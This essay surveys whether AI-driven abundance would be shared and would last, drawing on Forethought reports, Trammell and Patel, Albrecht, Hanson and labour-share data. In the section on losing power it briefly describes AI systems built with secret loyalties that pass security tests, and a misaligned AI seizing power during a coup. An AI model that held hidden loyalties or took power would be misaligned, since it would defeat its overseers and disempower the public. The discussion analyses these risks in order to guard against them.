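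A dollar spent on copies is worth five billion times as much to her as a dollar spent on the shared good, so nobody acting alone buys any of the shared good. But if everyone agrees to contribute equally, each dollar she gives brings $10 billion to the shared good. That is worth 0.05 units to her, twice what she would get from a dollar spent on copies. Everyone would therefore stop buying copies, cut spending on basics from $400 to $100, and give the other $9,900.

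| Who decides | Basic goods | Copies of oneself | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination raises each person's total from 260 units to 505. Whether she then has most of what she values depends on how we measure it. If she owned the whole $100 trillion and spent it on copies of herself, she would have 2.5 trillion units, so the deal gives her about one five-billionth of the most she could have. But if the shared good is her idea of how the world should go, 99% of the world's wealth now funds it.

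The model assumes that people value both copies and the shared good linearly, and that everyone wants the same shared good. With these numbers, the deal is worthwhile only if more than five billion people join. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that people will prefer their private goods by a factor of only thousands or millions, in which case much smaller groups would be enough.

Free-riding is a harder problem, because each person has a reason to keep her money and let others pay. If everyone else contributes, a person who keeps her $9,900 gains 250 units and loses about fifty billionths of a unit. Governments deal with this by taxing people, including those who don't want what the taxes pay for.

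Forethought looked for a reliable voluntary alternative and didn't find one. In an assurance contract, people promise to pay only if enough others sign. A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if one person refuses, while one that requires 90% lets each person hope that enough others will sign. In one version of Forethought's model, 100 million people could each get a benefit worth $900 for $1, yet the contract succeeds only once in 100,000 tries. Advanced technology might make this worse, because people could alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good and so avoid being asked to pay for it. Forethought concludes that taxation is the best approach for now.

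It also discusses a stranger way to stop free-riding, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe contains vast numbers of beings who reason as she does, her choice to contribute or free-ride is evidence that they will choose the same, so she can't expect to be the only free-rider. This argument will persuade only people who treat their own choices as evidence about strangers they can never affect.

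Even perfect coordination achieves nothing for some preferences. People who divide their money in fixed shares between private wants and a shared good, as many seem to do today, would give no more to the shared good however cheap it became. Spreading wealth widely can also reduce what people give. Suppose each person needs one unit of wealth for private wants and gives away the rest. A single owner of 100 units would give 99, but 50 people with two units each would give only 50 in total.

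People may also prefer to coordinate with a smaller group. Someone who values her nation's benefit a hundred times as much as humanity's will do better by joining a billion compatriots than 10 billion people worldwide. And the goal a group shares may be harmful or worthless. Forethought considers excessive punishment of wrongdoers harmful and vast nature preserves in space worthless, though someone who wants planets left untouched would disagree about the preserves.

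### Threats, bans and the timing of a bargain

People who can make binding deals can also make credible threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Unlike ordinary trade, this threat will probably leave Bob thinking the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in.

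If people carry out threats, they could destroy most of the gains from trade while using few resources. If, on some moral view, a given amount of resources can do a hundred times as much harm as good, then using 1% of all resources for harm cancels out the good done with the other 99%. Even if nobody carries out a threat, people with good values may lose most of what they own to those more willing to make threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they have not studied the subject closely, and that researchers publish little about it because the knowledge could make threats more likely. They are not sure that every group would accept a law against threats, or that the law would last. If such a law lasted, they think compromise would fail to produce a mostly-great future only on linear views.

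A majority could also ban the things that a minority values most. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill notes that most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who values only pleasure might consider the best goods money can buy. Trade is less likely to help the right values if a few people hold all the power, because those few may not include anyone who holds those values.

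The timing of the bargain also matters. Economists often model bargaining with mathematician John Nash's rule, which picks the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains. Suppose two people who start with nothing bargain over a fixed stock of resources. One is poor enough that her value rises with the square root of her share, while the other's value is linear. Nash's rule gives her a third of the stock and him two thirds. She gets 58% of the value she would get from the whole stock, and he gets 67%, so both get more than half. If they wait until she is rich and her basic wants are satisfied, she also values further resources linearly. The rule then splits the stock equally, so each gets only half the value of the whole.

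Like Drexler's argument, this is a reason to bargain early. But it works only if she judges the deal mainly by what she wants while poor. If she already has a weak linear want and applies it to billions of galaxies, it will outweigh all her basic needs, and the rule will give her nearly half from the start.

MacAskill used to think that, if humanity survived, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. The arguments about convergence and trade at first moved him closer to 10%, and after studying them further he settled on 5 to 10%. He considers trade between people with different values the most likely way to get near the best feasible future. His figure is a personal best guess at the average across possible futures, and a typical future could achieve much less. For example, a one-in-fifteen chance of a near-perfect future, with almost no value otherwise, would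 give about the same average. He also says that his optimism doesn't account for the risk of suffering on a vast scale, which he calls "a big caveat".

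## Would the abundance be shared, and would it last?

People need something to offer before they can bargain for a share of the abundance. Most people own little, and their claim on what the economy produces comes from their work. An employer who pays too little loses workers, and a government that treats people badly enough loses taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. If machines can do all of that work, people without property lose this bargaining power.

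### Who would own the machines?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past. Piketty, a French economist, argued in 2013 that without strong redistribution, wealth concentrates over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In their view, extra machines added little without more workers to use them, just as a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. So when the rich built more machines, the return on each one fell and wages rose, which limited the owners' share of income.

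Robots that can also do the manual work remove this check. Owners can keep adding machines without running short of workers, and their share of income rises towards 100%. Pay need not fall, however. If output grew a hundredfold while workers' share of it dropped from 50% to 5%, workers would still earn ten times as much in total. But they would depend far more on what they owned themselves or what the machines' owners let them have.

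Ownership is already very unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1% of households hold 54% of the publicly traded stock that American households own, and the poorest half hold 1%. The poorer half keep about half their wealth in their homes, and Trammell and Patel doubt that a cheap house will gain much from automation. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. For American incomes it is 0.42 before redistribution. Trammell and Patel suggest that under full automation it might settle at about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

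Unequal returns would widen the gap further. If two fortunes start equal and one grows at 8% a year while the other grows at 10%, the second will make up 86% of their combined value after a century. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is to import machines and combine them with cheap labour.

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated across the world, could stop inequality from becoming extreme. A country that imposed such a tax alone would lose investment to other countries, since a robot factory needs no local workforce and could operate in international waters or in space. But they think redistribution would be easier in one respect, because society would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage them to work hard.

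The economist Brian Albrecht disagrees with much of this. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he accepts that the owners' share of income may rise a great deal but considers 100% an extreme case. It would require either that machines replace people perfectly in every task or that capital keep accumulating forever. Capital accumulates only while a new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward the saver for waiting. AI hardware goes out of date quickly, and if it loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, every new machine must return more than 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with workers still receiving 20% or 30% of income. Until then, Albrecht argues, a capital tax would hurt the people it was meant to help, because savers would build fewer machines and wages would fall.

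His point about taxes matters most in the decades when people still live on wages, and less if wages become trivial, although a capital tax would then slow growth, as Trammell and Patel admit. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that labour's share of income falls towards zero in every standard model if automation goes far enough. Albrecht doubts it will go that far. Even in his milder outcome, owners of capital would receive most of the income, but workers earning a fifth of it could still go on strike.

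In the United States, income has been shifting from workers to owners. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), which puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. Another official measure, which covers nonfarm businesses, fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

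AI can explain only a small part of this fall. Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) includes a chart showing that the second measure was already down to between 54% and 57% for most of the period since 2010. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far. He thinks the outcome depends heavily on whether competition makes AI cheap and available everywhere or a handful of companies keep the gains, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

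### Would a tiny share be enough?

Inequality on this scale might not matter much. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, the blogger Scott Alexander makes fun of well-paid people in Silicon Valley who fear joining a "permanent underclass". He thinks a few oligarchs are unlikely to capture everything, and that people would be fine even if they did. Dario Amodei has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, so Alexander jokes that the worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

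The arithmetic supports his claim. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. If capturing it multiplied the world's $400 trillion of wealth by a billion, and the oligarchs kept all but a thousandth of one percent, the rest would still come to $500 million for each of eight billion people. That wouldn't buy everyone a home in the best location, but it would pay for a warm house and good health. Not all the oligarchs would have to be generous, because one of them could pay for everybody.

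But the argument applies only in an unusual political situation, where the powerful can't be forced to share, yet choose to, keep choosing to, and protect what they have given from rivals who want to take it back. If democracy survives, voters can tax the owners and don't need gifts. If it doesn't, the law that would protect a poor person's moon may not survive either. A worker can refuse to work if her employer cuts her pay, but someone living on a gift or a government payment has no similar leverage if the next ruler decides that people with her opinions should get half as much.

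Countries may have a reason to promise more than a tiny share. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that committing to share power and benefits with China would be in America's interest, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. This is the same reasoning as Drexler's, and it likewise gives no reason to share to a leader whose values are linear in resources.

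Voters might insist on a share before AGI arrives, and many already doubt that they will get one. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports on surveys of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts in the United States from August to October that year. Asked whether AI's effect on the country over the next 20 years would be positive, negative or equally both, only 17% of the public chose positive, compared with 56% of the experts. Asked whether AI was more likely to benefit or harm them personally, 24% of the public and 76% of the experts chose benefit. Neither question was about whether most people would gain, and the answers measure expectations, not outcomes. They are also two years old. Since then, according to Reuters, a backlash against the rapid construction of AI infrastructure has helped to swing the 2026 midterm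 elections.

### Losing power suddenly or slowly

Voters can insist on a share only while their votes count. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Today a coup needs many people, and their summary on the Effective Altruism Forum explains that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate.

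AI could remove this protection in several ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into the systems they sell, including military robots that pass every security test. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that surpasses human experts at strategy, hacking and designing weapons. MacAskill lists some defences in *How to Make the Future Better*: AI that obeys the law and refuses to help with coups, limits on what even senior executives can access, and several suppliers for military systems.

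A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* objects that the plotters would have to trust their AI. They couldn't easily use people to keep it in check during the coup, so a misaligned system could take power for itself and keep it. If so, a coup is a less reliable way for a small group to take control than that report suggests, but everyone else would lose their power whether the plotters or the AI ended up with it. The objection also weakens as AI becomes better at doing what its owners want.

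People could lose power without anyone plotting to take it, through steps that are all legal and in many cases popular. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on human participation. Companies needed workers and customers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeated them. As AI takes over each of these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens. A company that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, and a state that collects its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens. Each change also makes the others more likely, because the companies' money influences both laws and culture.

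Trammell and Patel doubt that democracy must fail once labour is worthless. They argue that power can also come from the ability to destroy things, which AI may spread widely. They hope societies can leave ordinary people with enough of this power to demand a say, but not enough to destroy the world. A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied in the comments on their essay, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, that engineered viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A government that feared its citizens' capacity for violence would also have a reason to want fewer citizens, or to confine them.

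The reply seems right to me about violence, but a better objection is that if people have AI advisers that really work for them, those advisers can warn them early, while they still have votes and jobs to bargain with. MacAskill recommends giving citizens such advisers for this purpose. Gradual disempowerment would then happen only if people saw the danger and still failed to act together, as they often have with other slow problems.

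### Who gets to claim space?

An early lead could also become permanent without a coup. MacAskill warns that a country or company that reached the solar system's resources first could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Nearly all the other resources that people will ever use lie beyond the solar system, so the rules for claiming them could determine who owns most resources in the long run.

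Those rules are unclear. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars nations from appropriating the Moon or any other celestial body, but Universe Today reports that lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers private claims. The space lawyer Tanja Masson-Zwaan told National Geographic that it does, and added that a company can make money from a place without owning it. The United States already takes a permissive view of private mining in space. The Space Settlement Institute, a campaign group, wants legislation that would let permanent settlements claim and resell the land around them. It considers this urgent because SpaceX announced in February 2026 that it would prioritize building a city on the Moon.

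MacAskill would rather people waited before taking resources in space. He suggests temporary limits, perhaps starting only once AI progress speeds up sharply or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. He also suggests requiring international agreement for claims outside the solar system.

Ownership could do lasting harm even if everyone became rich. The LessWrong post *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* criticises a hopeful scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which people's wealth before AGI becomes permanent ownership of galaxies, and some people buy up other people's galaxies. The underclass is rich by 2026 standards. The post's author expected much worse and would be grateful for such a future, but still objects to making it the default. Someone who sold a galaxy in the first year for a better house would permanently give up her own and her descendants' say in the future.

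### Hanson's dreamtime

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that the abundance would last even if everyone got a fair share. In *This Is the Dream Time* (2009), he argued that we live in a brief and unusual period of plenty between two very long periods of scarcity. He was still using the phrase "dream time" in 2025, in The Generalist's *Modern Meditations*.

For most of history, population rose whenever food supplies did, so most people stayed near subsistence, the income at which a population can just about replace itself. Over the last two centuries, wealth has grown faster than population, partly because people have had fewer children as they became richer. But some groups, such as the Hutterites, a farming religious community, have had large families in rich societies. If children tend to keep their parents' habits, these groups will make up a growing share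 of each generation. If one person in a thousand belonged to a group that grew by 2% a year while the rest of the population stayed constant, the group would outnumber everyone else in about 350 years.

Growth then runs into physical limits. At 1% a year, a population multiplies 10<sup>22</sup>-fold in about 5,100 years:

ln(10<sup>22</sup>) / ln(1.01) = 50.66 / 0.00995 ≈ 5,091

That would be enough to give every star in the cosmic endowment as many people as Earth has now, but settlers couldn't have reached most of those stars by then. They can't travel faster than light, so the volume of space they can reach grows at most with the cube of time. After *t* years, that volume grows by at most 3/*t* a year, a rate that drops below 1% after 300 years and keeps falling. In 5,100 years they could reach about two billion stars, if stars were as common everywhere as they are near the Sun. Each star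 would then have to support more than four trillion times Earth's present population. If the population grew by 0.1% a year instead, it would still reach the same size in about 51,000 years.

Better technology could support more people around each star, but only up to a limit. Hanson points out that an economy that doubled only once a century would grow about 10<sup>3000</sup>-fold in a million years, and our galaxy has only about 10<sup>70</sup> atoms. Once population grows faster than wealth, income per person falls until even the people who most want descendants can barely replace themselves.

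Digital minds could bring this about much sooner. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson described emulations, copies of human minds that run on computers. Factories could make them so quickly that their numbers would drive wages to near subsistence. Multiplying a population 10<sup>22</sup>-fold takes only 73 doublings.

Hanson thinks these poor descendants could still be basically happy. The neighbour who wants happy people on every planet might be delighted with them. But most of these descendants would not have the plenty AI leaders promise.

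The obvious remedy is to limit reproduction, including the copying of minds. The limit would have to cover nearly everyone, because a single colony that escaped it could eventually outnumber all the rest. Hanson agrees that strong central controls could prevent a return to subsistence, but he doubts they would be desirable and has warned that a world government without rivals might slowly decay. MacAskill thinks AGI could enforce some commitments indefinitely, which would make such controls more feasible than they seemed in 2009. But he also wants major new laws to expire unless people renew them, and a limit on reproduction that lapsed even once could be very hard to restore.

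Stable property rights are another possible answer. Trammell and Patel argue that when income comes from capital, people who start rich and save patiently end up with most of the wealth, rather than those with the most children, because large families divide their holdings into smaller pieces. Hanson partly agrees. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about emulations, humans who own capital grow rich while the emulations work for subsistence wages. Stable property rights would protect the owners' abundance but wouldn't extend it to nearly everyone, because the people without capital keep multiplying. Those rights would also have to hold against a majority that grew larger every year.

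Trammell and Patel add that if governments succeeded in capping inequality, the future might belong to those with the highest birth rates after all. An equal payment to every person, for example, would give the most money to whichever group multiplied fastest, and each payment would shrink as the population grew. So a society that shared its wealth equally would need to limit births and copies even more than one that left its wealth with the rich.
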